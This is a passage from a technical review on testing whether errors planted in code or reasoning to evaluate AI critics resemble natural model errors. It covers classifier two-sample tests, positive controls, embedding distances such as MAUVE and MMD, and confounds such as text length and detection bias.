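Li and colleagues state in a proposition that the audit's AUC gives a lower bound on the distance between the two distributions but no upper bound. The lower bound follows from the relation between AUC and TV in the previous section, under which an AUC of 0.572 requires a TV of at least about 0.07. There is no upper bound because a linear classifier of this kind responds only to differences in averages, a weakness they call first-moment blindness.

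The list function gives an example. Suppose half of the tasks ask for separate lists and half for one shared list, and every answer does the opposite of what its task asks. In the natural errors, the model has misread the task, so its comment matches its code. In the planted errors, an editor has changed the code and left the original comment in place, so the two disagree. A discriminator receives two numbers for each answer:

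| | Comment promises separate lists | Code makes separate lists |
|---|---|---|
| Natural, first half | 0 | 0 |
| Natural, second half | 1 | 1 |
| Planted, first half | 1 | 0 |
| Planted, second half | 0 | 1 |

Both numbers average one half in both collections. The rule "planted if the comment and the code disagree" is always right, so TV is 1, but a linear classifier does no better than chance. Its score is a + w·x, where x holds the two numbers and w their weights. When both weights are zero, the slope of the training loss is proportional to the difference between the average x of the planted errors and that of the natural ones, which is zero. Logistic loss is convex, so this point is a minimum, and the usual ridge penalty, which discourages large weights, makes it the only one. With unlimited data, every answer therefore gets the same score and the AUC is exactly 0.5.

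A linear audit can therefore score exactly at chance even when the two distributions don't overlap at all. The same is true of logistic regression on embeddings, unless the embedding already contains a number that records whether the comment and the code agree.

The proposition shows only that the audit cannot rule out a large difference between Li and colleagues' simulated records and the real ones, not that there is one. Classifiers that can combine features, such as decision trees or a fine-tuned language model, do not have first-moment blindness. On a sample of 3,000 patients, the linear audit had an AUC of 0.641, while boosted decision trees reached 0.735 on the same summaries. Ignoring sampling error, this raises the minimum TV from about 0.15 to 0.27.

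Even a flexible classifier can score near chance when planted and natural errors have very different distributions. Suppose a billion possible errors are divided at random into two halves, with planted errors drawn from one half and natural errors from the other. TV is again 1, but a classifier can't learn from a few hundred training examples which half a new error belongs to. Real methods of planting probably leave more regular traces than a random division does, so if a strong discriminator finds no trace, that is some evidence that the two distributions are close. The strength of that evidence depends on which traces the discriminator would have found.

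### Positive controls

A researcher can test whether the discriminator detects giveaways by adding a known one, which is called a positive control. One way is to take only natural errors and divide them at random, by host text, into two groups. Running the whole procedure on these groups, including training, should give an accuracy near 50%. If it doesn't, something is wrong with the split. The researcher then inserts a distinctive phrase into some items of one group and runs the whole procedure again to check that the discriminator finds it.

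If a share s of one group carries a phrase that never occurs in the other, the best possible accuracy is 50% plus half of s. A phrase in 40%, 20% or 10% of that group therefore allows an accuracy of 70%, 60% or 55%. The smallest share that the procedure reliably detects measures its sensitivity. If a discriminator scores 51% on planted against natural errors, and 59% on a control where a fifth of one group carries such a phrase, the 51% is evidence against a giveaway as obvious and common as that phrase. If the control also gives 51%, the original score is very weak evidence against one.

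The controls have to resemble the differences that worry the researcher. A discriminator that detects a phrase may still miss a comment that contradicts its code, so such contradictions need their own control, perhaps made by rewriting the comments in one group to disagree with the code. The control should also use the same number of training and test items as the real comparison, because a discriminator trained on 5,000 items may detect a difference that it would miss with 500.

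Li and colleagues ran controls after their audit passed three more sets of simulated records, with AUCs between 0.714 and 0.727. They added measurement noise of up to 0.15 standard deviations to real records and, separately, raised or lowered heart rates uniformly by 15 beats per minute. The audit flagged neither change. The researchers had capped drug responses in the simulated records at 11.25 beats per minute, so the audit missed a heart-rate shift larger than any of those responses. The shift should alter only one of the 644 summaries, the average heart rate, which may explain why the audit missed it. Li and colleagues call the simulated records' pass weak evidence, which seems right.

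### Real differences that may not matter

High accuracy on properly separated test data is much easier to interpret than near-chance accuracy, because if it is too high to be luck, the two collections differ. The difference may still be unimportant. For example, a contractor may always put spaces around multiplication signs.

The audit separated Li and colleagues' simulated records, as stored, from real ones with an AUC of 0.968 or more. The researchers had designed these records to contain simulated drug doses and no missing values. A comparison that put the real gaps and treatments back gave AUCs between 0.714 and 0.727.

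The course reviews show more directly that synthetic data can be easy to detect and still be useful for training. GPT-5.4 recognised almost every synthetic review, yet a model trained on synthetic reviews and then on real ones did at least as well on a real collection as one trained only on real reviews (0.784 against 0.767 on F1, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1). A model trained only on synthetic reviews scored about half as high as the one trained only on real reviews.

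Aperstein and Apartsin also identified and corrected two differences between synthetic and real reviews. Their generator had chosen the sentiment for each topic independently, so only 22% of synthetic reviews with several topics had the same sentiment throughout, compared with 50% to 72% in three real collections. Correcting this reduced the trained model's errors in judging sentiment on two real collections. The generator had also combined topics too evenly, but correcting that made no difference. A discriminator could have used either pattern, and its accuracy would not have shown which one was worth fixing. A difference between planted and natural errors that affects training is one possible reason why models trained on errors injected into arithmetic solutions did not learn to correct their own.

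### Two ways to reach 60%

The same accuracy can also come from different patterns. Suppose first that 20% of planted errors contain a phrase that never appears in natural errors, and the other 80% match natural errors exactly. The best discriminator identifies the errors with the phrase and has to guess on the rest. TV is 0.2 and the best accuracy is 60%.

Suppose instead that no planted error carries a phrase, but planted errors tend to occur in slightly longer lines. Line lengths follow a bell curve in both collections, with the averages half a standard deviation apart. The best discriminator labels every line above a certain length as planted, and its accuracy is again about 60%.

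The discriminator's scores show whether the planted errors differ from natural ones by a marked phrase or by longer lines. If a fifth of the planted errors contain a marked phrase, those errors score 1. The remaining items all score 0.44, because they include 80 planted errors for every 100 natural ones. If the planted errors have longer lines instead, the scores spread smoothly around one half and hardly any are near 1.

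| | Phrase in a fifth of planted errors | Slightly longer lines throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Planted errors scoring above 0.9 | 20% | almost none |
| Share planted among the highest-scoring tenth of all items | 100% | about 71% |
| Best accuracy after discarding the highest-scoring fifth of planted errors | 50% | about 60% |

These figures assume an ideal discriminator. Since a real one may be overconfident, the share of planted errors among the highest-scoring items is a safer guide than the scores. In a test set of 200 items, the researcher would check whether nearly all of the top 20 are planted or only about 14.

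The researcher can fix the marked phrase by removing it or discarding the items that contain it, and the rest of the collection is fine. Discarding items does not fix the longer lines. Once the highest-scoring fifth is gone, the planted collection has no very long lines, and their absence distinguishes it from the natural one. The researcher has to change how the errors are made or resample the whole collection so that line lengths match.

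The two patterns also affect a critic's test score differently. A critic that otherwise finds half of all errors but has learned the phrase would find 60% of the planted ones, so the test would overstate its ability by 10 percentage points. Slightly longer lines would be little help in spotting any single planted flaw, but they would still distort the score of a critic that happens to do better on long lines.

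### A target or an alarm

Near-chance accuracy is arguably a reasonable target when developing planted errors. A C2ST takes little compute compared with training a critic, and a bad score can lead to a specific improvement. An early version of Li and colleagues' simulated records had an AUC of 0.9999, mainly because of timing. Real records of creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, repeated the previous value in 97% of hours, whereas the simulator wrote a new value every hour. On the 3,000-patient sample, correcting the timing and restoring gaps in the treatment data lowered the AUC from 0.963 to 0.641. These changes made the records more realistic, which anyone can check without deciding what an AUC of 0.641 proves.

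Developers who keep revising a prompt to remove the cues that one judge mentions may meet their target with text that fools only that judge. The course-review judge recognised five synthetic reviews in the first round, one in the second and none in the third, yet GPT-5.4 easily recognised whole synthetic reviews. A second discriminator of a different type would guard against this, provided the developers never consult it while revising.

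The more cautious approach is to investigate when a C2ST's accuracy is high and draw no conclusion when it is low. This is logically safe but gives developers no stopping point. With enough test items, the test will nearly always detect a difference, so developers still need to decide how large a difference they will tolerate. Li and colleagues' threshold of 0.75 was lenient, because a discriminator that reaches it implies a TV of at least 0.29.

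The two uses are compatible if the claim is modest, because a C2ST cannot establish that planted errors are indistinguishable from natural ones. A developer can work towards a low score, confirm it with a fresh discriminator, and report which positive controls that discriminator detected. Others can then check a claim such as "Our discriminator scored 51%, and it would have found a phrase that appeared in a fifth of the items."

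## MAUVE and other distances between sets of embeddings

A researcher can also compare planted and natural errors without training a discriminator. An existing language model turns each text into an embedding, and a formula measures how far apart the two sets of embeddings are. Researchers developed these formulas to compare the output of generative models with real text or images, and all the experiments described here make that kind of comparison. Applying their results to planted errors is an inference that still needs testing.

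### From two sets of texts to one score

MAUVE (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) is a common choice for text, and it could be used to compare planted errors with natural ones.

1. Run every text through a language model and keep one vector per text.
2. Pool all the vectors and sort them into k clusters of similar vectors.
3. Work out what share of the planted errors falls in each cluster, which gives a histogram P. Do the same for the natural errors to get a histogram Q.
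4. Mix the two histograms: R = λP + (1−λ)Q, for many values of λ between 0 and 1.
5. For each λ, plot a point whose horizontal position is exp(−c·KL(Q‖R)) and whose vertical position is exp(−c·KL(P‖R)). The constant c is usually 5.
6. Measure the area under the resulting curve. It is at most 1, and it equals 1 only if the histograms are identical.

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another:

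KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(j) · ln( P(j) / Q(j) )

The sum runs over the clusters j. It is the average, over items drawn from P, of the logarithm of the ratio of the item's cluster's probability under P to its probability under Q. It is zero when P and Q are the same, and swapping them generally changes it. It is infinite if P includes a cluster that never occurs in Q, such as a kind of bug that editors plant and models never produce. Mixing avoids this because R includes every cluster that occurs in either collection.

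Suppose that there are only two clusters, one of loops that stop too early and one of shared lists such as `[[]] * n`. The planted errors divide evenly, so P = (0.5, 0.5), while the natural errors are mostly loops, so Q = (0.8, 0.2). At λ = 0.5 the mixture is R = (0.65, 0.35), which gives

KL(Q‖R) = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.65) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.35) ≈ 0.054

KL(P‖R) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.65) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.35) ≈ 0.047

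With c = 5, the point is (exp(−0.27), exp(−0.24)), or about (0.76, 0.79). As λ goes from 1 to 0, the curve runs from (0.38, 1) to (1, 0.33). The area under it, including the strip to the left of 0.38, is about 0.88.

The total variation distance between these histograms is 0.3, so a discriminator could reach 65% accuracy even though the MAUVE score is 0.88. The score also depends on c, and with c = 1 the same histograms score above 0.99. Changing c doesn't affect which of two curves is higher, so MAUVE is better suited to ranking collections than to measuring how different they are.

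### Fréchet distance and maximum mean discrepancy

Fréchet distance, which is widely used for images, summarises each set of vectors by its average and its spread. Its square is

‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² + tr( Σ_P + Σ_Q − 2(Σ_P Σ_Q)^½ )

μ_P and μ_Q are the average vectors. Σ_P and Σ_Q are the covariance matrices, which record how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

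Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares similarities between individual items. Its square is

E[s(x, x′)] + E[s(y, y′)] − 2E[s(x, y)]

E stands for an average, x and x′ are two random planted errors, and y and y′ are two random natural ones. The function s, called a kernel, measures how similar two vectors are. A standard choice is s(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The researcher chooses σ, which sets how quickly s falls. If planted errors resemble each other more than they resemble natural ones, the first term exceeds the last and MMD tends to be large.

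An example with one number per error shows how the three measures differ. Suppose half of the planted errors have the value −1 and half have +1, while the natural errors follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The Fréchet distance is zero because both collections have the same mean and standard deviation. If MAUVE uses two clusters that meet at zero, each cluster contains half of each collection and the score is 1, although narrower clusters would reveal the difference. The squared MMD is about 0.044 with σ = 1, but below 0.00000001 with σ = 10, because a kernel that wide gives almost every pair of values nearly the same similarity.

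Fréchet distance is the natural choice when every planted error differs slightly in the same direction, because that moves the average but may not move many errors into different clusters. MAUVE is better at detecting a different mix of kinds of error, provided that the kinds fall into separate clusters. MMD with this kernel is zero only when the two distributions of embeddings are the same, so with enough data it can detect any difference between them. With limited data, its power depends on σ.

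MMD also suits small collections of natural errors. The covariance matrix of 768-dimensional embeddings has nearly 300,000 distinct entries, far too many to estimate from a few hundred errors. MMD doesn't require estimating covariances or clustering the embeddings, and shuffling the planted and natural labels gives a p-value.

### How MAUVE did against human judgement

In 2021, Pillutla and colleagues tested MAUVE on text from the language model GPT-2 and on news and stories from similar models. They compared 5,000 machine continuations at a time with human ones. With the largest GPT-2, always choosing the most likely next word, which produces repetitive text, scored 0.02. Sampling from the model's full range of words scored 0.88, and excluding the least likely words raised this to 0.94. MAUVE also fell as continuations grew longer, which fits GPT-2's known tendency to drift off topic, whereas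 Fréchet distance implausibly improved with length.

The team also asked 214 crowd-workers to compare texts in pairs, and used their answers to rank eight combinations of model and sampling method. MAUVE had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the workers' judgments of which text was more human-like. In a comparison closer to C2STs, the team trained a discriminator for each combination. The correlation between MAUVE's ranking and the ranking by discriminator accuracy was 0.96 for news and 0.89 for stories.

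Pillutla, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models*, repeated the comparison with the crowd-workers more strictly. They added half an item to every cluster count to reduce the effect of nearly empty clusters, and reported the lowest correlation consistent with the variation between runs, which was 0.86. MAUVE and the workers ranked some pairs differently. The workers found the largest GPT-2 with full sampling more human-like than a smaller one that left out unlikely words, but MAUVE ranked the smaller one higher.

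These results show that MAUVE could rank systems that wrote whole passages with more or less obvious faults. Planted and natural errors may differ in only a few words of otherwise similar text, so telling them apart is much harder.

### Why the clusters matter more than the curve

Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, asked which part of MAUVE explains its success. They calculated several standard divergences in two ways, from clusters of embeddings and from estimated probabilities of the texts. Every divergence agreed better with human judgement when calculated from clusters. Two older divergences did slightly better than MAUVE's area under the curve, so the area seems to matter little.

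Clusters are a poor approximation to the distribution of texts. Pimentel and colleagues split the KL divergence between two distributions of texts into the divergence between their clusters and a remainder for differences within clusters. The remainder can't be negative, so clustering can hide a difference but, apart from sampling noise, can't create one. Pillutla and colleagues (2023) prove a similar result for embedding, which can only shrink a divergence or leave it unchanged. A high MAUVE score therefore can't rule out a large difference, and neither can near-chance classifier accuracy.

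Pimentel and colleagues tested what the clusters leave out by altering human-written articles and comparing them with other, unaltered ones. Shuffling all the words changed the divergences a lot, but deleting every "a", "an" and "the" barely changed them. The articles without those words still scored closer to human text than GPT-2's output did. If embeddings of code behave similarly, MAUVE would miss an editor's habit of putting spaces around the multiplication sign.

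### Where in the text the error is

The choice of embedding can matter far more than the choice of formula. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) took human-written paragraphs of about 256 tokens (words or parts of words) and replaced ten consecutive tokens in each with random ones. They compared the damaged paragraphs with 1,000 intact ones, using embeddings from GPT-2 and from RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in missing words.

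| Position of the ten random tokens | MAUVE with GPT-2 | MAUVE with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| No damage | 0.961 | 0.969 |
| Start | 0.949 | 0.037 |
| Middle | 0.898 | 0.100 |
| End | 0.005 | 0.036 |

Ten random tokens hardly changed the MAUVE score computed with GPT-2 unless they came at the end of the text, although a reader would notice them immediately. MAUVE uses the vector for a text's final token, and He and colleagues found that GPT-2's attention is concentrated on the words just before each token. A GPT-2 score for planted errors could therefore depend mainly on how close the errors are to the end of the text.

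MAUVE can also miss errors when it uses RoBERTa embeddings. When He and colleagues swapped sentences within a paragraph, which disturbs its logic but leaves each sentence intact, MAUVE did not fall steadily with either GPT-2 or RoBERTa embeddings. Pimentel and colleagues did detect a rearrangement using GPT-2, but they had exchanged the first halves of different articles, which probably also mixed their subjects. A planted error in a proof is more like a swap within one paragraph, because the subject stays the same and only the reasoning fails. MAUVE did detect the swaps with embeddings from ELECTRA, a model trained to spot replaced words. With those embeddings, it also penalised missing articles and prepositions more drastically than other metrics did.

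### Truncated text and weak embeddings

Many embedding models only use text up to a fixed number of tokens. *ACTG-ARL* (Hu, McKenna and colleagues, 2026), a paper on generating synthetic text that protects privacy, lists the default limits of five models that earlier work had used with MAUVE: 75 tokens for one, 128 for another and 256 for the other three. The scientific abstracts in its datasets average about 300 tokens and the clinical notes about 450, so the shortest limit covers a quarter of a typical abstract and a sixth of a typical note.

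Truncation can invalidate a comparison of errors. If errors are equally likely anywhere in a 450-token text, a limit of 256 tokens excludes 43% of them. A planted error in the excluded part does not change the text's embedding. The score may then be high because the embedding model never processed the errors.

Hu and colleagues also computed MAUVE for one synthetic dataset with several embedding models, and the weaker models gave higher scores than a stronger, more recent one. The two models they call weak are among those with low default input limits of 75 or 256 tokens, so truncation may explain part of the gap. For their own experiments, they chose models trained on scientific or medical text, with a limit of 512 tokens.

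An embedding that gives a lower score isn't necessarily more accurate, since it may separate the collections by something irrelevant. Positive controls are a better basis for choosing an embedding. The researcher adds a giveaway and keeps the embedding only if the distance increases.

*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to private synthetic data, notes that people generating data rarely have access to embeddings from the model that will use it, so they rely on general-purpose ones such as RoBERTa. Someone who plants errors to test an existing critic may have access to the critic's internal vectors. A distance computed on those vectors would reflect differences that the critic represents, which seems more relevant than a distance computed on general-purpose embeddings. However, the critic may not use all of those differences in its judgements.

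### What to embed

MAUVE embeds whole texts, which made sense in its original use because a model had written the whole continuation. With planted errors, most of the text is unchanged. If an editor changes eight tokens in a 400-token program, and the embedding is the average of all the token vectors, the changed tokens make up 2% of that average. The effect could be larger because each token's vector also depends on its neighbours, but programs written for different tasks differ throughout, so the clusters will probably group programs by task.

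Whole-text MAUVE can mislead in both directions. If the planted and natural errors come from the same tasks, the score could be close to its maximum even if every planted bug has a telltale comment beside it. If the tasks differ, the score could be low even if the errors are of the same kind. The RoBERTa results show that a small change can move a whole-text embedding a long way, but that change was ten random tokens, which are gibberish, while a bug like `[[]] * n` is ordinary code. The researcher should measure how far such a bug moves an embedding, for instance by embedding programs before and after the edit.

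An alternative is to embed a window around the error, such as the faulty line and the five lines on either side. The same eight tokens make up 20% of the average in a 40-token window. The window for the list function would include the comment that describes the lists as separate, so the embedding could reflect the contradiction. The window would miss a contradiction with a definition 200 lines earlier, and an error made by deletion has no faulty line to centre the window on. Planting records give exact positions, while a person marking natural errors may choose a whole function. It would therefore be safer to have the same person or model locate both kinds of error without knowing which is which.

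The researcher could instead embed the edit, by subtracting the corrected text's vector from the faulty text's vector, which should cancel out much of the host text's contribution. A planted error comes with its correct version, but somebody has to write a correction for each natural error, and they may also tidy up the rest of the function. The distance would then reflect how people repair code. Having one person or model repair both kinds of error without seeing the original text would reduce this problem, but it would also discard the known correct versions, which are one of the main benefits of planting.

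A fourth possibility is to embed a short description of each error, such as "all entries refer to the same list". This removes the wording and layout of the surrounding text and leaves mainly the kind of mistake. One writer should describe both collections without knowing the origin of each item. If contractors describe their own planted bugs and raters describe the natural ones, the embeddings may differ because of who wrote the descriptions.

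Fixed categories could replace free descriptions. Hu and colleagues had a language model label each abstract on eight attributes, including its research area and method, and then compared how common each label was in real and synthetic text. They used the Jensen–Shannon distance, the square root of the average of KL(P‖R) and KL(Q‖R) at λ = 0.5. This distance is about 0.23 for the loops and shared lists above. For errors, the attributes could be the type of mistake, its severity and whether it contradicts a nearby comment. Some labels will be wrong. On Hu and colleagues' abstracts, two runs of the same labelling model agreed on 84% of labels, and a different model agreed with it on 69%. If wrong labels are equally common for planted and natural errors, they make the two collections look more alike than they are.

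Windows and descriptions seem the most useful pair. If planted flaws and natural errors are close in their descriptions but far apart in their windows, that would suggest that editors plant the right kinds of error but write them, or the code around them, differently. If the descriptions are also far apart, the mix of errors is a likely cause, and the editors can change how often they plant each kind.

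### Comparing natural errors with each other

None of these distances has a fixed value that counts as close. Even two samples from the same distribution rarely fill the clusters equally, so their MAUVE score is usually below 1. If each sample has n items and the k clusters are about equally common, chance alone makes each KL divergence at λ = 0.5 roughly k/(4n). Hu and colleagues follow the MAUVE developers' advice to use one cluster for every ten synthetic texts, which makes each divergence about 0.025. The score is then about 0.96, close to the 0.961 and 0.969 that He and colleagues obtained for undamaged human paragraphs.

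The number of clusters changes this baseline. With 200 errors in each sample, 20 clusters again give about 0.96 for identical distributions, but 50 clusters give only about 0.8. A score of 0.85 would therefore suggest a real difference with 20 clusters and none with 50. Fewer clusters reduce the noise but hide more of the differences within each cluster. Pillutla and colleagues (2023) derive a bound on the total error which suggests that the number of clusters should grow with the cube root of the sample size. They assume an ideal way of dividing up the texts, and in practice they use 500 clusters for 5,000 texts.

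A researcher can measure the baseline on their own data. For example, they can split 400 natural errors at random into two halves of 200, keeping versions of the same host text together, and calculate the distance between the halves. Repeating this 100 times shows how much the distance varies by chance. The researcher then compares samples of 200 planted errors with samples of 200 natural ones, using the same embedding and number of clusters. If MAUVE is between 0.93 and 0.97 for the natural halves and around 0.85 for planted against natural, the two kinds of error differ by more than chance would explain. The repeated splits reuse the same errors, so shuffling the planted and natural labels is a better way to get a p-value.

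Equal sample sizes are essential. Comparing all 400 natural errors with 4,000 planted ones would be less noisy than comparing two halves of 200, and this mismatch could make a real difference look like chance. Text length also matters, because shorter texts tend to get higher scores. The ranking-model paper *RankGen* (2022) averaged MAUVE over five runs because one text generator's scores ranged from 0.759 to 0.803. A difference of 0.02 between two ways of planting errors may therefore be due to chance.

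A second baseline helps to judge whether a difference is large, as GPT-2's text did for Pimentel and colleagues. Here, that baseline could be the distance between natural errors from two different models. If planted errors are no further from one model's errors than the other model's errors are, it is hard to call them unusually artificial, at least in the respects that the embedding captures.

### When a distance is more useful than a discriminator

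A distance is most useful for comparing many ways of planting errors. To compare 30 versions of a prompt with discriminators, a researcher would have to train 30 of them, and fine-tuning a large language model each time takes a lot of compute. With a distance, the researcher embeds the natural errors once and each new batch of planted errors once. MAUVE's high correlation with discriminator accuracy on news and stories gives some support for using it to choose the few best versions. The researcher can then train a discriminator on those versions, with natural errors that were not used to choose them.

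MMD also has an advantage when samples are small. With 100 natural errors, a C2ST that holds out half of them for testing has only 50 to train on, while MMD uses all 100 to measure the difference. This advantage disappears if the embedding barely reflects the errors, and it is smaller when the C2ST uses cross-validation.

MAUVE's histograms can also help distinguish two kinds of mismatch. Clusters with planted errors and almost no natural ones suggest that the planted set includes mistakes models don't make, while clusters with only natural errors suggest that it omits mistakes they do make. A discriminator's overall accuracy combines both kinds, but its scores for individual items can separate them.

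A trained discriminator is usually better than a distance between fixed embeddings for deciding whether two collections differ at all, provided there are enough errors to train it. The discriminator can learn that one small feature, such as a comment that contradicts the next line, matters more than everything else in the text. A distance between fixed embeddings can't adjust the weight that the embedding gives that feature. The discriminator's balanced accuracy also gives a lower bound on the total variation distance, while a MAUVE score of 0.88 can be interpreted only against its baselines.

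## Controlling for length, position and other confounds

A discriminator that correctly tells planted errors from natural ones 65% of the time has found a difference between two sets of texts, but that difference may have nothing to do with the errors. If the planted errors are in short programs and the natural ones are in long programs, the discriminator can tell them apart by counting lines. Length is then a confound, meaning that it differs between the samples but is not a property of the errors. Most of the evidence on how well controls for confounds work comes from similar problems, such as telling AI-written text from human text.

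### How the samples can differ

| Confound | One way it can arise |
|---|---|
| Length | Contractors pick short programs because they are quicker to edit |
| Position of the error | A script plants errors at random steps, while a model's own errors cluster |
| Topic | The planted errors are in algebra and the natural ones in geometry |
| Task difficulty | Editors work on answers to easy tasks, and models fail on hard ones |
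| Source model | An older model wrote the texts that the editors received |
| Formatting | The editing tool strips blank lines from the end of each file |
| Number of errors | Editors plant one error per text, while a failed answer often contains several |

Position is an easy confound to overlook. *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) notes that mistakes can concentrate near the start of a chain of reasoning, where a model misapplies a premise, or near the end, where it draws a wrong conclusion. A researcher can plant errors in the same pattern, but must first measure where the natural ones fall. *ARCHER* (2026), a paper on training small models to reason, divides the number of the first wrong step by the total number of steps, so an error at step 6 of 8 scores 0.75. This ratio has a weakness for matching planted errors to natural ones, because it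 also depends on how much the model writes after its mistake. A model that gets lost may write ten extra steps, for 18 in total, and the score then drops to 0.33 although the error is still at step 6.

### Failed tasks and noticed errors

Natural errors come from tasks the model failed, while editors usually plant errors in answers it got right. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) planted errors only in valid reasoning. For comparison, the researchers labelled 200 faulty GPT-4 transcripts by hand and kept 74 after removing bad questions and answers that were right but badly formatted. Seven of the 74 contained the kind of calculation error they had planted. They took this as preliminary evidence that such errors occur naturally, which is fair, but about nine in ten of the natural failures were of some other kind.

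A researcher can reduce this problem by using only tasks that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. Editors plant errors in the successful attempts, and the failed attempts supply the natural errors, so both samples cover the same tasks. But this leaves out natural errors from the hardest tasks, which the model never solves. Suppose a model always solves 60 tasks out of 100, solves 20 half the time and never solves the other 20. One attempt at each task produces about 30 failures, 20 of them from the tasks it never solves, so the comparison leaves out about two-thirds of the natural errors.

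The other selection effect is that the natural sample includes only errors somebody detected. Suppose half of a model's errors are obvious and half are subtle, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 30% of the subtle ones. Out of 100 errors, they catch 45 obvious and 15 subtle ones, so the natural sample is 75% obvious. A planted collection that perfectly matched all the model's errors would be 50% obvious. A discriminator that labels every subtle error "planted" and every obvious one "natural" would have a balanced accuracy of 62.5% instead of 50%, only because reviewers missed more of the subtle errors.

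The researcher can send the planted errors through the same reviewers and keep only those they catch. Obvious errors then make up 75% of both samples, but the result applies only to errors that such reviewers notice. Alternatively, the researcher can weight each natural error by one divided by its chance of detection. The most straightforward way to estimate that chance is to count how many planted errors the reviewers catch. This assumes that planted and natural errors are equally hard to catch, which is close to what the test is supposed to find out.

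### A worked example with length

Suppose that 70% of planted items and 40% of natural items are short, and that within each length group the planted and natural errors match exactly. A discriminator that labels short items "planted" and long ones "natural" gets 70% of the planted items and 60% of the natural ones right. Its balanced accuracy is 65%, and the 15 points above chance are due entirely to length.

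Reweighting corrects this by adjusting the natural items to match the planted items' mix of lengths. Each short natural item gets a weight of 0.70/0.40 = 1.75, and each long one gets 0.30/0.60 = 0.5. Short items now make up 0.40 × 1.75 = 70% of the weighted natural sample. The discriminator still classifies 70% of the planted items correctly, but only 30% of the weighted natural ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50%.

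The weights have to be applied in training as well as in scoring. A discriminator trained on unweighted items may learn to use only length. Its weighted accuracy would then be 50% even if planted and natural errors differed considerably within each length group.

Unequal weights also make the sample less informative. A standard approximation for the equivalent number of unweighted items is (Σw)²/Σw², where w is an item's weight. For 100 natural items, with 40 short ones weighted 1.75 and the other 60 weighted 0.5, this gives 100²/(40 × 1.75² + 60 × 0.5²), or about 73.

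Matching is simpler than weighting. Suppose 70 of 100 planted items are short, but only 40 of 100 natural errors are. The researcher pairs 40 short planted items with the 40 short natural ones and 30 long natural items with the 30 long planted ones, then discards the rest, including 30 natural errors. Exact matching also becomes impractical as the number of confounds grows. Seven confounds with only two levels each produce 128 combinations, so 100 natural errors cannot cover them all.

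Both methods require a decision about which mix of lengths to use. Suppose planted and natural errors match in short texts, so that a discriminator has 50% accuracy there, but it can separate them with 80% accuracy in long texts. With the planted items' mix of lengths, its balanced accuracy is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 80% = 59%. With the natural items' mix, it is 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 80% = 68%. The natural mix is more relevant if the aim is to predict how a critic will do on natural errors. Reporting the accuracy for each length group is safer still.

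### What the confounds achieve alone

Before adjusting for confounds, a researcher can train a classifier on them alone and see how well it does. Maier, Zaiss and Bayer (2026), in *Beating the Style Detector*, did this for AI-written imitations of 81 people's writing. Their main classifiers separated human texts from imitations using embeddings meant to capture an author's style, with each person's texts kept on one side of the split. A second set of classifiers used only text length.

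| AUC against human text | Style embedding | Length alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.952 | 0.517 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.931 | 0.880 |

The main classifiers recognised Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 about equally well, but length was nearly useless for recognising Opus 4.7 and highly informative for GPT-5.5. Maier and colleagues conclude that the Opus 4.7 result reflects style and the GPT-5.5 result is mostly due to length.

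The second conclusion goes further than the evidence, because a high baseline shows only that length could produce most of the accuracy, not that the main classifier used it. Maier and colleagues trained a classifier on human text and Opus 4.7 imitations, then tested it on GPT-5.5 imitations, where its AUC was 0.913. Length barely distinguishes the Opus 4.7 imitations from the human text, so this classifier had probably learned something about style that also applies to GPT-5.5. Retraining on texts matched for length would settle whether the main classifier used length.

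A low score from a length-only baseline can also mislead, because the classes may differ in length in a way the baseline can't detect. Nearly all the imitations were between 100 and 200 words long. If the human texts had a similar average length but varied more, a classifier that can only separate longer texts from shorter ones would do no better than chance, while one that can pick out a middle range would do well. The baseline should therefore be as flexible as the main discriminator.

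Baselines of this kind have overturned results in membership inference, which tries to tell whether a text was in a model's training data. Researchers test membership inference methods on texts known to have been in the data (members) and texts known not to have been (non-members). In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) trained simple classifiers that did not use the model, and these beat the best published method on all eight datasets they examined. In one dataset, the members were Wikipedia pages from before 2017 and the non-members dated from 2023 or later. A classifier based on word counts found 94.7% of the members while wrongly flagging 5% of the non-members, compared with 43.2% for the best published method.

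Two of the datasets are especially relevant because their makers had tried to remove such differences. For a collection of image captions, the makers applied the same quality filter to both samples, translated the non-members into English and chose a subset in which a classifier had difficulty, on average, telling the two samples apart. Das and colleagues then searched for short strings of characters typical of members. Their rule identified 8.9% of the members at a false-alarm rate of 1%, compared with 2.5% for the best published method. The clues included stray Russian letters, which the translation program seldom produced. The rule's balanced accuracy is only about 54%, so a researcher who looked only at the average could easily have missed the remaining difference between the samples.

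In the other dataset, both samples were books published between 1850 and 1910, but the members had entered the online library Project Gutenberg earlier than the non-members. The library had since changed the preface it adds to each book, including the ending of a web link from .htm to .html. Using such clues, Das and colleagues found 55.1% of the members at the same false-alarm rate. They still found 16.6% using the text of the books alone, so matching on publication date had left other differences between the samples.

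An editing tool could leave similar traces in planted errors. Running the same formatter over both samples removes many of these traces, but a critic that trains on the unformatted texts can still learn from them.

### Testing what the errors add

*Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (Zhao, Maini and colleagues, 2025) responds to this criticism in a related field. Dataset inference tests whether a model was trained on a whole collection of texts by comparing how it responds to that collection and to similar texts it has never seen. Small differences between the two sets can ruin the comparison. Zhao and colleagues divided one blogger's posts at random and trained a model on some of them. A classifier could barely separate two sets of posts that the model had not seen, with AUCs from 0.520 to 0.586. Yet in all five trials, the existing method falsely indicated that the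 model had been trained on one of these sets.

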